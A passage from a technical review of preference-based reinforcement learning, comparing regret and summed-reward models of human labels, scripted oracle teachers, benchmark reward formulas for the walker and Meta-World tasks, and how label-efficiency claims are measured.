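Knox and colleagues recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to find out which account fits people better. The subjects learned to drive a delivery van on a grid. The reward is +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either ends the episode. Each move adds −1 or −2, depending on the road surface, while a coin adds +1 and a roadblock −1. The instructions stated these rewards in dollars.

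Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths on a 10 × 10 map. Knox and colleagues discarded "can't tell" answers and removed subjects who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. That left 1,812 labels from 50 subjects. Both accounts give a definite prediction for every pair, because the subjects knew the reward function and the map is small enough to compute optimal values.

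On labels held out from fitting, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing at even odds. Regret predicts people's answers better, but neither predicts them well. A model that always gave the subject's answer a probability of about 57% would have a loss of 0.57, and one that always gave it about 54% would have a loss of 0.62. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because an answer of "same" adds a loss of at least 0.69 under either formula.

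A second analysis held the gap in summed reward constant. Subjects still tended to prefer the segment whose position had improved more from start to end, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This is better evidence that people look beyond the reward within the segment than the difference in loss is.

Knox and colleagues also learned reward functions from the human labels. With roughly 18 to 90 labels, the regret formula led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward formula. With about 180 or more, both formulas always led to near-optimal driving, though regret usually gave a slightly higher average return. The summed-reward results depended on a second batch of pairs that Knox and colleagues had collected solely to improve that formula's performance. Without that batch, summed reward did worse than random driving.

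Part of this handicap comes from the driving task, where episodes vary in length because they end when the van arrives. Labels based on summed reward do not determine the zero point of the learned reward, and if the reward per step comes out positive, the best policy is to drive around forever. On the DeepMind Control Suite, all episodes are equally long, so a wrong zero point does not change which policy is best. Regret's advantage in learning to drive is therefore weaker evidence about the walker than the subjects' choices are.

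### Teaching people to use one rule or the other

People might also adopt whichever rule the experimenter asks for. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the delivery van task. One group saw each segment's summed reward or regret on the screen. Another learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised using it. A third group had the same training, then labelled a new task with a spaceship. For a fourth group, only the question changed, from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

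| Intervention | Target rule | Subjects (intervention / control) | Labels closer to the target rule | Learned reward better than control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | summed reward | 39 / 42 | yes, p < 0.01 | yes |
| Number on screen | regret | 43 / 42 | yes, p < 0.01 | yes |
| Training, same task | summed reward | 10 / 10 | yes, p < 0.01 | no, worse |
| Training, same task | regret | 10 / 10 | yes, p < 0.01 | yes |
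| Training, new task | summed reward | 10 / 10 | yes, p < 0.01 | yes |
| Training, new task | regret | 10 / 10 | no clear difference | yes |
| Question only | summed reward | 9 / 9 | yes, p < 0.05 | yes |
| Question only | regret | 9 / 9 | slightly, not significant | yes |

The significance levels probably overstate the certainty, because the tests compare single labels, and labels from the same person are not independent. In the smaller groups, each person supplied about 50 labels.

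On the spaceship task, the untrained control group followed regret more closely than the trained group followed summed reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take this as a sign that people use regret naturally, even though calculating it tires them. On the van task, subjects trained to use summed reward gave labels that fit the formula better, but the rewards learned from those labels worked worse. The researchers attribute the worse rewards to information those labels leave out.

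They also added tunnels that move the van to a random place, so that a good decision could have a bad outcome. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make subjects weigh outcomes, but it instead moved their answers significantly towards regret. Human labels therefore depend on the instructions as well as the person, and the scripted teachers don't simulate this effect.

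### Newer evidence and objections

There are few direct tests outside this grid. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared animated clips, with each segment's total reward displayed above it as a guide for close calls. In the kind of comparison the paper illustrates, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total, on the grounds that a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. The paper gives no count of how often this happened. The observation also does not clearly favour regret, because the written reward may not include the volunteers' dislike of clumsy movement at all. In that case, the summed-reward and regret accounts would both be wrong, since both start from the written reward.

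*SP3O* (2026) objects that regret assumes people understand how every action changes the environment, well enough to estimate how much return is still attainable. This assumption is modest for a van on a grid, but it is harder to believe that a layperson can tell how much return a quadruped could still collect from a particular leg position. *SP3O*'s own formula lies between summed reward and regret, using a version of the $Q$ function but assuming less about what people know.

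Another difficulty is that the formula assumes optimal behaviour after the clip ends, while people may expect otherwise. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for regret, but also points out that people imagine how an unfinished attempt will continue, and that their preference may reverse if they expect it to end badly. For example, someone who has repeatedly watched a walker fall may not give it credit for a promising posture.

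### What speaks for summed reward

The simplest argument for summed reward is that the scripted teacher only has to add up rewards the simulator already produces. Computing regret requires optimal values, so the teacher would have to solve the task first. An algorithm that fits a reward function using the regret formula also has to estimate new optimal values whenever that function changes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues themselves call summed reward appealing because it is simple and much research builds on it.

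The two rules also agree in a deterministic task when both segments begin in the same state and run until the episode terminates. The difference in regret between two segments equals the difference in their summed rewards plus the difference in how much their state values changed, and this second difference vanishes here because no value remains at the end. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on this kind of agreement and generates its simulated labels by comparing the summed rewards of whole trajectories. Each label then covers many actions, which makes it harder to tell which of them mattered. B-Pref's queries don't meet the conditions for agreement, since its short segments can start and end anywhere in an episode.

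Even where the rules disagree, an algorithm that assumes the wrong one may still find the right behaviour. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people answer by regret but the reward model is fitted as if they had answered by summed reward, the network learns an approximation of the optimal advantage. If it learned the advantage exactly, the best action in every state would have a reward of 0 and all others less, so an agent that maximises the total would choose the best action each time and the optimal policies would stay the same. Learning may also become easier, because the immediate reward already accounts for the action's later consequences. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) cites the same equivalence.

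If the approximation makes the learned values too high along some loop of states, an agent can collect reward by repeating the loop. When episodes have a fixed length, an error that is the same in every state is harmless, but one that varies between states could still lead the agent to the wrong place. Knox and colleagues offer this result as one reason methods built on summed reward work as well as they do with human labels. So PEBBLE could succeed with people who judge by regret, although its results with the oracle teacher would not show how many labels it needs from them.

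### A regret-based teacher for Meta-World

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, brought regret to the robot arm. Their algorithm, CPL, has no reward model. It uses an identity from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the framework behind soft actor-critic and its bonus for varied choices. In that framework the optimal advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the optimal policy gives it:

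$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus. Hejna and colleagues substitute the right-hand side into the regret formula for preferences and train the policy $\pi$ directly on the labels. For each pair, the loss falls if the policy makes the preferred segment's actions more probable relative to the other segment's. Given unlimited labels that follow regret, CPL provably learns the optimal policy.

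To test it, Hejna and colleagues needed a scripted teacher that can compute the regret of every segment. For each of six Meta-World tasks, they recorded 2,500 episodes of a mediocre policy and sampled 64-step segments from them. They then trained a soft actor-critic agent on the true reward until it succeeded every time. They calculated the optimal value of a state by averaging the critic's output over 64 actions drawn from this expert policy. For each segment, the teacher adds the segment's reward to the value of its last state and subtracts the value of its first. It prefers the segment with the higher result.

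A regret-based teacher requires far more than SimTeacher, which only adds up rewards. The task must already be solved, and the critic must also be accurate for clumsy behaviour that an expert would never show, which is why the expert's training data included the mediocre recordings. Hejna and colleagues also changed the environments, making the goal visible to the policy because a hidden goal makes the reward look random, and randomising the arm's starting position. Accurate estimates were still hard to obtain. Several ways of computing the advantage that are equivalent in theory gave conflicting labels in practice, so they chose the one that usually agreed most with the others. A regret-based teacher can therefore make errors that depend on the behaviour in the clip.

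### Whether the labelling rule changes the ranking of methods

With 10,000 of these labels and numerical states as input, CPL beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks. The main method it was compared with, P-IQL, fits a reward model by assuming that preferences depend on summed reward, then uses that model to train a policy with an algorithm for fixed datasets. When the policies took images as input, CPL and P-IQL performed about equally well with the same number of labels.

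Hejna and colleagues argue that the regret labels should help P-IQL, because a learned advantage is an unusually informative reward, so it is not obvious that these labels put it at a disadvantage. Labels based on summed reward are more worrying for CPL. With them, P-IQL would learn the reward it assumes, whereas CPL would treat reward earned within the clip as evidence of good decisions, even if the actions led to a worse position. CPL's lead would probably shrink, but the Meta-World comparison does not test this because it uses only regret labels.

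Hejna and colleagues also ran both methods on small sets of human labels for D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour. CPL scored 109 to P-IQL's 89 on one hopper dataset, but 48 to P-IQL's 72 on one walker dataset. They suspect that the walker labels fit regret poorly because a single person produced them using rules planned in advance. That would mean the labelling rule changed the ranking, but the two datasets also differ in the simulated body and the quality of the recordings.

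Other papers can't settle the matter, because they differ in data and competing methods as well as labels. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) label Meta-World segments by total reward. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) models preferences by regret but allows a teacher that uses either true rewards or $Q$ functions. A clean test would label the same pairs by both rules and rerun every method on each set of labels.

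*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) again takes its labels from a trained soft actor-critic critic, on the same six tasks. Its method reached the highest return on the door-opening task but had a relatively low success rate, which the paper attributes to an imprecise reward function. The critic learned its values from that function, so a teacher that judges by regret reproduces the function's errors.

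## The benchmark reward as both teacher and examiner

A scripted teacher starts from the benchmark task's reward function, whether it adds up rewards or computes regret. Researchers use the same function to score the trained agent. On B-Pref's walker and quadruped tasks, the teacher compares two clips by their true reward, and the agent's result is its return on that same reward. Some research on language models uses a similar setup, with a trained "gold" reward model in place of the hand-written function.

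A high score in this set-up shows that an algorithm recovered a known function from comparisons. This is not trivial because the agent never observes the function and the labels cover only a small part of its behaviour. Lee, Smith and Abbeel report that on the walker, quadruped and cheetah tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels matched a soft actor-critic agent trained directly on the true reward. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues also plotted the learned and true rewards at each step for trained agents, and the two curves aligned reasonably well, though on different scales.

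The score does not show whether the reward function captures what a person wants. If an engineer leaves something out of the reward, the scripted teacher's labels carry no information about it, and the agent loses no points for getting it wrong. An agent trained by people who care about the missing feature could score lower, because it might give up some benchmark reward to satisfy them.

### What the walker's reward measures

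In the code that Tassa and colleagues published with the DeepMind Control Suite, the reward for walking depends on three numbers between 0 and 1:

- The height term $h$ is 1 if the torso is at least 1.2 m above the ground, and falls to 0.1 at 0.6 m.
- The posture term $u$ is $(1 + \cos\theta)/2$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the torso and the vertical.
- The speed term $v$ rises in a straight line from 0 at a standstill to 1 at a forward speed of 1 m/s, and stays at 1 above that.

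The reward per step is

$$r = \frac{3h + u}{4} \cdot \frac{5v + 1}{6}$$

An upright walker that stands still earns 1/6 per step, or about 167 over an episode of 1,000 steps. At half the target speed it earns 0.58 per step, and at full speed it earns 1. Because the reward multiplies a posture term by a speed term, a walker that slides along the ground at full speed, with its torso horizontal and 20 cm up, earns only about 0.13 per step, less than one that stands still.

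The reward has no term for leg use, smoothness or effort. An agent that hops on one leg at 1 m/s with its torso high and upright gets a perfect 1,000, while one that strides on both legs at 0.8 m/s gets 833. The speed term also doesn't penalize speeds above 1 m/s, so a walker can run and still get the full score, as one did in the crowd study discussed later.

### What the robot arm's reward measures

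Meta-World's rewards have more stages. In Sweep Into, where the arm has to move a puck into a hole, the formula that Yu and colleagues give has a grip term $c$ and a placement term $p$, both between 0 and 1. The grip term grows as the gripper's fingers surround the puck, and reaches 1 only if the gripper also closes. The placement term grows as the puck approaches its goal. While the puck is more than 5 cm from the goal, the reward per step is

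$$r = 2c + 2\,\frac{c\,p}{c + p - c\,p}$$

Within 5 cm, the reward is 10. The fraction is the Hamacher product, a smooth version of "and" that is high only if both terms are high. For example, it is about 0.1 when $c = 0.9$ and $p = 0.1$.

The placement term is $p = 1/(1 + 9x^2)$, where $x$ is the puck's distance from the 5 cm zone divided by its starting distance from the goal. (The general formula in the paper has an evident misprint that would make some values negative.) For a puck that starts 25 cm away, the stages are worth the following:

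| Situation | $c$ | $p$ | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingers partly around the puck, puck not yet moved | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| Puck gripped but not yet moved | 1 | 0.15 | 2.3 |
| Puck gripped, 10 cm from the goal | 1 | 0.74 | 3.5 |
| Puck within 5 cm of the goal | any | 1 | 10 |

The reward therefore favours a particular way of doing the task. An arm could sweep the puck into the hole without gripping it, but it would earn less reward along the way.

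### How dense reward helps a teacher rank failures

Both formulas are *dense* rewards, which give partial credit at almost every step. They let a scripted teacher rank two failed attempts by differences that a person watching the video might miss. Suppose the arm holds the puck 15 cm from the goal in one clip and 14 cm from it in another. Over B-Pref's 25 steps, the rewards add up to 70.5 for the first clip and 73.1 for the second, so the oracle teacher always picks the second.

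The ranking can also depend on how an engineer weighted the reward terms. In one clip, a walker stands upright and still. In another, it leans forward by 30 degrees with its torso at 0.7 m and shuffles along at 0.3 m/s. Over 50 steps, standing earns a reward of 8.3 and shuffling earns 8.0. If the walker shuffles at 0.4 m/s, it earns 9.6 and the oracle teacher's preference reverses, although the walker travels only about ten centimetres farther in a one-second clip. Someone who wants the robot to walk might prefer the shuffling walker at either speed, or might consider both clips equally useless.

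The alternative is *sparse* reward, which the agent gets only for success. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a version of Meta-World in which the reward is 1 while the task's success condition holds and 0 otherwise. With this reward, every failed clip totals zero, so a scripted teacher has no basis for choosing between two of them. If one clip in a hundred contains a success, about 98% of randomly chosen pairs contain none, and nearly all the teacher's labels would be ties or arbitrary choices.

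Lee and colleagues left sparse reward out of B-Pref because it raises a separate problem, how the agent finds its first success, and they suggest it as a direction for future work. Leaving it out makes reward-learning methods easier to compare, but it also gives the teacher an unusually detailed measure of progress. A human teacher's sense of progress is probably less detailed than that measure but more detailed than sparse reward. People can see that an arm is nearer to the puck, which sparse reward ignores, but they can't measure the distance to the centimetre or combine it with the grip in fixed proportions.

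### When return and success disagree

On Meta-World, B-Pref reports the success rate instead of the return, so the labels and the score come from different functions. This only reduces the circularity, because Meta-World's designers wrote both functions and the reward also peaks when the task is solved. An agent that maximised the Sweep Into reward perfectly would put the puck in the hole as soon as possible and collect 10 at every remaining step. But success rate and return can rank imperfect agents differently, and most comparisons with small label budgets produce imperfect agents.

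Suppose one agent grips the puck, brings it to 10 cm from the goal within 50 steps and holds it there for the remaining 450. It earns about 1,560 in those 450 steps but fails the task. Another agent fumbles for 400 steps at 0.7 per step, then gets the puck into the hole and leaves it there for the last 100. It earns 1,280 in total and succeeds. Scoring by return would rank the failing agent higher.

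The same conflict can affect individual labels. A 25-step clip of the arm holding the puck still 10 cm from the goal earns about 87. In a second clip, the arm pushes the puck without closing its fingers, earning 1.5 per step for 20 steps, and gets it into the hole for the last five, for a total of 80. The oracle teacher therefore prefers the first clip, although someone who knows the task would almost certainly choose the second because it ends in success. The regret-based teacher from the previous section would probably also choose the second, since it ends in a much better state.

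The door-opening result in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* is a real case of a high return with a low success rate. The reward formula that Yu and colleagues published may explain this. It gives all eight of its door-opening points when the door is at any angle between about 91 and 120 degrees, and up to two more for the gripper. Success depends instead on the door's position, so an agent may be able to earn nearly full reward without completing the task.

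Success rates from different papers may not be comparable even when the reward functions are identical, because some papers, such as *Chunking the Critic*, count only successes at the final step.

### Two versions of the Meta-World reward

The reward functions are often not identical either. McLean and colleagues call Meta-World's original rewards V1 and the undocumented rewards that replaced them V2. The original designers wrote V1 for one task, picking up an object and placing it behind a wall. It guided the gripper through six steps, and they removed steps to adapt it to other tasks. On some tasks, an agent that optimised the resulting function would never reach a high success rate. For V2, they wrote mostly separate functions with similar scales. PPO, a standard algorithm, then reached about 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks.

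McLean and colleagues reran several methods that train one agent on many tasks at once, using both reward versions and ten seeds, to measure the effect on published comparisons. Among these, MOORE combines several specialised sub-networks, Soft Modularization routes each task through different parts of a shared network, and PaCo builds each task's network from a shared set of parameters. The table gives success rates in per cent on sets of 10 and 50 tasks.

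| Tasks and reward version | MOORE | Soft Modularization | PaCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, published | 88.7 | 71.8 | 85.4 |
| 10 tasks, rerun on V1 | 61.4 | 71.4 | 26.2 |
| 10 tasks, rerun on V2 | 83.2 | 84.9 | 73.6 |
| 50 tasks, published | 72.9 | 61.0 | 57.3 |
| 50 tasks, rerun on V1 | 61.2 | 60.6 | 18.6 |
| 50 tasks, rerun on V2 | 65.3 | 65.8 | 58.4 |

When both methods train on ten tasks with the V2 reward function, Soft Modularization scores slightly higher than MOORE, and with V1 it leads by ten points. The published figures show MOORE ahead by 17 percentage points, largely because they compare its V2 result with Soft Modularization's V1 result.

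The result for 50 tasks is less clear. The main table of *Meta-World+* lists MOORE at 65.3% on V2, level with Soft Modularization, but an appendix lists 72.0% for what appears to be the same experiment. With the higher figure, MOORE would keep about half of its published lead. McLean and colleagues also could not reproduce the published 90% for another method, PCGrad, on ten tasks. They obtained 70.5% and suspect that the original experiments used a version of Meta-World that no longer exists.

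The effect also depends on the algorithm. MAML, which learns a starting point for adapting quickly to new tasks, did about equally well with V1 and V2. RL² did much worse with V1 than with V2, probably because its network takes the raw reward as an input.

### What the versions mean for preference-based papers

McLean and colleagues did not test any preference-based methods, so the size of the effect on those methods is unknown. The reward version could matter more for them than for ordinary reinforcement learning, because it also determines the teacher's labels. On a task where optimising V1 does not lead to success, an algorithm could learn the teacher's reward function perfectly and still have a low success rate. A worse algorithm might have a higher success rate if its teacher used V2.

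The V1 reward function also takes into account whether the gripper closed around the object in an earlier step. The reward models in PEBBLE and PrefPPO receive only the current state and action, so they could not represent such a function exactly, even with unlimited correct labels. The V2 design required the reward to depend only on the current state.

The version also changes the Stoc teacher's error rate, which depends on the scale of the rewards. In the earlier example, a gap of 1% of the maximum reward per step led to an error rate of 8% on V2. With a V1 reward that reaches 1,200 per step, the same relative gap adds up to 300 over 25 steps, and Stoc almost never errs. According to *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later benchmark, MTBench, multiplied the dense reward by 0.01. On that scale the gap over 25 steps would be 0.025, and Stoc would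 err 49% of the time. Two papers could therefore both report results for "the Stoc teacher on Meta-World" even if one teacher was nearly perfect and the other answered almost at random.

The scale may affect the true-reward baseline too. An agent trained directly on V1 needs a critic that can learn values in the thousands. PEBBLE's critic doesn't have to, because its reward model squashes its output to between −1 and 1. In the multi-task experiments, the critic's error was much larger with V1. If the same happens on single tasks, a preference-based method could come closer to its baseline on V1 simply because the baseline is weaker.

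Comparisons within one paper are safer if every method uses the same reward version. Comparisons between papers require the same reward version and the same success rule. Otherwise, a difference of ten or fifteen percentage points is hard to interpret. McLean and colleagues recommend that researchers report the version and rerun competing methods instead of copying published numbers. Their new release keeps both V1 and V2 so that others can repeat older experiments.

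### The case for scoring with a known reward

Despite these problems, a known reward makes scoring exact, easy and repeatable. It also helps researchers find out why an agent fails. The oracle teacher's labels are correct by definition, so if an agent trained on them does badly, the cause must lie in the choice of queries, the reward model or the reinforcement learning. With human labels, the annotators could also be the cause, and researchers would have no reference function to check the learned reward against.

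Used this way, the benchmark tests whether a method can learn from comparisons at all. A method that can't recover a simple reward function from thousands of correct labels has a serious weakness. Passing is weaker evidence that a method can learn from human teachers, for whom the right function is unknown.

Researchers can also take the labels from elsewhere and still use the benchmark to score the agents. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had a vision-language model compare or rank images of the Meta-World arm, then scored the agents with the benchmark's success test. They tried eight ways of collecting and using the labels, with five seeds each. The best average success rate was 92% for opening a drawer, 54% for closing a door and 45% for pressing a button. Their Oracle baseline, evidently trained with access to the benchmark's reward, reached 86%, 100% and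 88% on the same tasks.

The large gaps on two tasks contrast with PEBBLE, which matched the true-reward baseline on all six of its Meta-World tasks. But the experiments differ in more than the source of the labels. PEBBLE's budgets on Meta-World ranged from 2,500 to 50,000 labels, while Katkuri and colleagues asked for only 728 comparisons or rankings in their main comparison, four in each of 182 rounds. Their model also judged single images rather than clips.

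Katkuri and colleagues had to suit their teacher by choosing tasks whose completion is easy to see. They also moved the camera closer to the object and made the robot transparent so that it would not block the view. The models they tried still struggled with scenes that involve grasping. A scripted teacher needs none of these adjustments because it reads positions directly from the simulator. Human annotators may also have trouble with an awkward camera angle, and a benchmark that labels from simulator states omits that difficulty.

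### Human labels for behaviour the reward leaves out

The leg-waving quadruped mentioned earlier was one of four demonstrations in which Lee, Smith and Abbeel gave PEBBLE their own labels. They watched one-second clips and spent at most an hour on each behaviour. Three of the four demonstrations taught movements for which the benchmark has no reward:

| Body | Behaviour | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
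| Cart with a pole | swinging the pole around | 50 |
| Quadruped | waving a front leg | 200 |
| Hopper | backflip | 50 |
| Walker | walking on both legs | 200 |

They also trained variations, such as waving a different leg or spinning in the opposite direction. This is evidence that the labels controlled the behaviour, since an agent that had found an unusual movement by chance during exploration would be unlikely to change it on request.

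In the walker demonstration, an agent trained on the benchmark's own reward achieved the maximum score while walking on only one leg. This was possible because the formula rewards only the torso's height, angle and forward speed. Lee, Smith and Abbeel trained another walker with 200 human labels instead, and it used both legs and moved more like a person.

Even unlimited labels from the oracle teacher would not have reliably corrected the one-legged gait. A clip of a perfect one-legged gait and a clip of a perfect two-legged gait both earn the full 50 points, so the oracle teacher prefers neither. If the two-legged walker is slightly slower, the teacher prefers the one-legged gait. An engineer could add a reward term for using both legs, but only after noticing the problem.

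The evidence for the human-trained behaviours is much weaker than for the benchmark results. Lee, Smith and Abbeel present all four outcomes only as frames and videos, without ratings from outsiders or a count of successful and failed runs. They knew which behaviour they wanted and how the algorithm worked, so their labels may have been more consistent than those of ordinary annotators. They also judged the results themselves, so the teacher was the examiner here, as in the benchmarks.

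## What claims of label efficiency measure

Most papers that introduce a method for preference-based reinforcement learning claim that it needs fewer labels than earlier ones. On the benchmarks, these claims rest on learning curves that plot the agent's true return or success rate against training time. Researchers have to reduce each curve to a number, decide which label budgets to test and choose a baseline. These choices affect the size of the claimed saving, and some affect which method ranks first.

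### Two versions of normalised return

A return of 600 may be good for one body and poor for another. Lee and colleagues therefore divide it by what ordinary reinforcement learning achieves on the same task:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average true return of the preference-based agent}}{\text{average true return of the true-reward baseline}}$$

In their main comparison, they measure this once performance has levelled off. They also give the true-reward baseline the same exploration phase as PEBBLE, so a method does not get a higher ratio merely because it explored first.

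Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, use the same name for a different quantity. This group at Apple computes the ratio throughout training and takes the average:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{R_t^{\text{pref}}}{R_t^{\text{true}}}$$

Here $R_t^{\text{pref}}$ is the true reward that the preference-based agent earns at point $t$ in training, and $R_t^{\text{true}}$ is what the baseline earns at the same point. The two definitions can rank methods differently, as in this invented example with five checkpoints:

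| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | At convergence | Averaged over training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-reward baseline | 200 | 600 | 900 | 950 | 950 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Method A | 160 | 480 | 720 | 760 | 760 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Method B | 40 | 240 | 630 | 950 | 950 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

Method B starts slowly but matches the baseline by the end, so it scores higher at convergence. Method A has the higher average because it stays at 80% from the start. Someone who trains a robot once and then uses it for years would choose B, while someone who can do only a short training run would choose A.

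The average can also exceed 1 for an agent that ends below the baseline. If the agent earns 150 at the first checkpoint and the baseline earns 50, the ratio there is 3. If the ratio is 0.7 at the other four checkpoints, the average is 1.16, even though the agent ends 30% below the baseline. Metcalf and colleagues report an average of 1.10 on the quadruped for four of the six methods they tested with 500 labels. Those agents may have ended above the baseline or only started faster.

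Averaging over training also counts performance from before the agent has received all the labels in its budget. In these experiments, a walker with a budget of 500 labels receives 50 in each of ten sessions, 20,000 steps apart, so almost 200,000 of its 500,000 training steps pass before it has them all. With a budget of 50, it starts with five. The average therefore favours methods that perform well with even fewer labels than the stated budget.

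Scores also depend on the denominator. In the appendix of Metcalf and colleagues, the older method, PrefPPO, scores 0.95 on the walker with 500 oracle labels, while PEBBLE scores 0.74. Yet the same paper leaves PrefPPO out of its image experiments because the method had performed poorly. The likely explanation is that each score is relative to the method's own learning algorithm, PPO for PrefPPO and soft actor-critic for PEBBLE. If PPO learns to walk more slowly than soft actor-critic, PrefPPO has a lower baseline to match.

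### Performance at a fixed budget and labels to a threshold

There are two common ways to measure label efficiency. B-Pref compares how well methods perform with the same number of labels, and repeats the comparison at several label budgets. Claims such as "ten times fewer labels" instead compare how many labels methods need to reach the same performance.

The walker results of Metcalf and colleagues illustrate both. The row below gives the better-behaved of the two versions of their method, REED. All scores are averages over training with the oracle teacher.

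| Labels | 50 | 100 | 200 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| REED | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

REED triples PEBBLE's score with 50 labels but adds only 0.05 with 1,000. On the quadruped, REED scores lower than PEBBLE with 50 labels (0.31 to 0.38) but higher with 250 (0.98 to 0.53). A comparison at a single budget can therefore show REED far ahead, slightly ahead or behind.

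The measured saving in labels depends on the score chosen as the threshold. On the walker, the smallest tested budget that reaches a score of 0.60 is 500 labels for PEBBLE and 50 for REED, a tenfold saving. At a threshold of 0.59, PEBBLE needs only 250 labels and the saving is fivefold. The difference between the two thresholds is tiny compared with the spread of about 0.2 between runs. The saving doubles because nobody tested a budget between 250 and 500 labels. Linear interpolation between those two budgets puts PEBBLE at 0.60 with about 270 labels.

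At a threshold of 0.90, the ratio is undefined because PEBBLE does not reach the threshold with any budget tested. At 0.50, REED passes with the smallest budget tested and PEBBLE needs 200 labels, so the saving is at least fourfold. Plotting performance against the number of labels avoids these problems, but each point requires a full set of training runs.

### What PEBBLE gained, and from what

PEBBLE's claim of label efficiency is based on a comparison with PrefPPO. Lee, Smith and Abbeel gave PEBBLE 400, 700 or 1,400 labels on the walker, cheetah and quadruped tasks, and gave PrefPPO 1,400 or 2,100. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched its own true-reward baseline, while PrefPPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward even with 2,100. PEBBLE also beat PrefPPO on six Meta-World tasks with comparable or smaller label budgets.

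In separate tests of the algorithm's parts on the quadruped, with 1,400 labels and ten runs, recomputing the stored rewards after each round of labels improved performance significantly. Adding the exploration phase made learning faster and raised the final return further.

Exploration also improved PrefPPO on the quadruped and the walker, so PEBBLE is not the only method that benefits from it. But only PEBBLE later trains its critic on the steps it collects while exploring.

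Lee, Smith and Abbeel also varied segment length on the quadruped. Labels on longer segments produced better agents than labels on single steps. Each counts as one label in a label budget, even though a person needs more time to watch a longer segment. Comparisons between papers are therefore fair only if the segments are the same length.

### Which pairs to ask about

Some queries teach the reward model more than others. If it already predicts a 99% chance that the teacher will prefer the first segment, a label that confirms this changes little. Lee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing pairs for PEBBLE on the quadruped, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 labels:

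- *Uniform sampling* draws pairs at random from the recorded behaviour.
- *Disagreement sampling* draws a larger batch at random and keeps the pairs on which the three reward models differ most about the teacher's answer.
- *Entropy sampling*, PEBBLE's original default, keeps the pairs with predictions closest to even odds.
- *Coverage sampling* keeps pairs that are spread as widely as possible over the recorded states.
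- *Hybrid sampling* first selects uncertain pairs and then spreads its choice among them.

Disagreement and entropy both measure uncertainty, but they can select different pairs. If the three models put the probability that the first segment is preferred at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for one pair, disagreement is high. If all three put it at 0.5 for another pair, disagreement is zero but entropy is at its maximum. Entropy sampling would select the second pair, and disagreement sampling would not.

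On the quadruped, both kinds of uncertainty sampling beat the other schemes. Coverage sampling was no better than uniform sampling and took longer to compute. The Equal teacher also labeled more of the uncertain pairs as ties, so these agents learned from fewer strict preferences but still earned higher returns. This is consistent with the earlier explanation of why ties can help.

In their own experiments with PEBBLE, Lee, Smith and Abbeel found that uncertainty sampling generally helped on the harder Meta-World tasks, but made little difference on the easier ones and gave no extra gain on the walker and the cheetah. Uni-RLHF has since tested query selection with human labels, as a later section describes.

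The timing of the queries mattered less. By default, PEBBLE uses the same number of queries in every session. B-Pref compares this with a schedule that starts with twice as many and then decreases, and one that starts with half as many and then increases. With the same total number of queries, neither schedule brought a big gain in most environments. Lee and colleagues suggest that a schedule that adapts to the agent's progress might do better.

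*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* criticises another feature of these schemes, their search of the whole replay buffer. An uncertain pair from early in training may show movements that the agent has long abandoned, and labelling it makes the reward model more accurate on behaviour that no longer occurs. The paper's method, QPA, instead draws its queries from recent behaviour, so that the labels are relevant to what the policy currently does. It also gives recent steps more weight when training the critic. The risk is that the reward model stays inaccurate on other behaviour, which could matter if the policy later changes.

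### SURF: labels from the model and from cropping

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) kept PEBBLE's queries and added training data for the reward model. The first addition uses pairs of segments that the teacher never labeled. The reward model predicts which segment the teacher would prefer, and if its confidence exceeds a threshold, the algorithm uses the prediction as a pseudo-label.

SURF's confidence threshold for pseudo-labels is 0.99 for some tasks and 0.999 for others. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 0.99 requires a gap of ln 99 ≈ 4.6 between the two predicted totals, or 0.09 per step over 50 steps. A probability of 0.999 requires a gap of 6.9. Pseudo-labels contain no new information from the teacher. Training on them extends what the model has already learned to more of the agent's behaviour and makes its predictions there more definite. If a confident prediction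 is wrong, this training reinforces the error, which may be why SURF did so badly with faulty teachers in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

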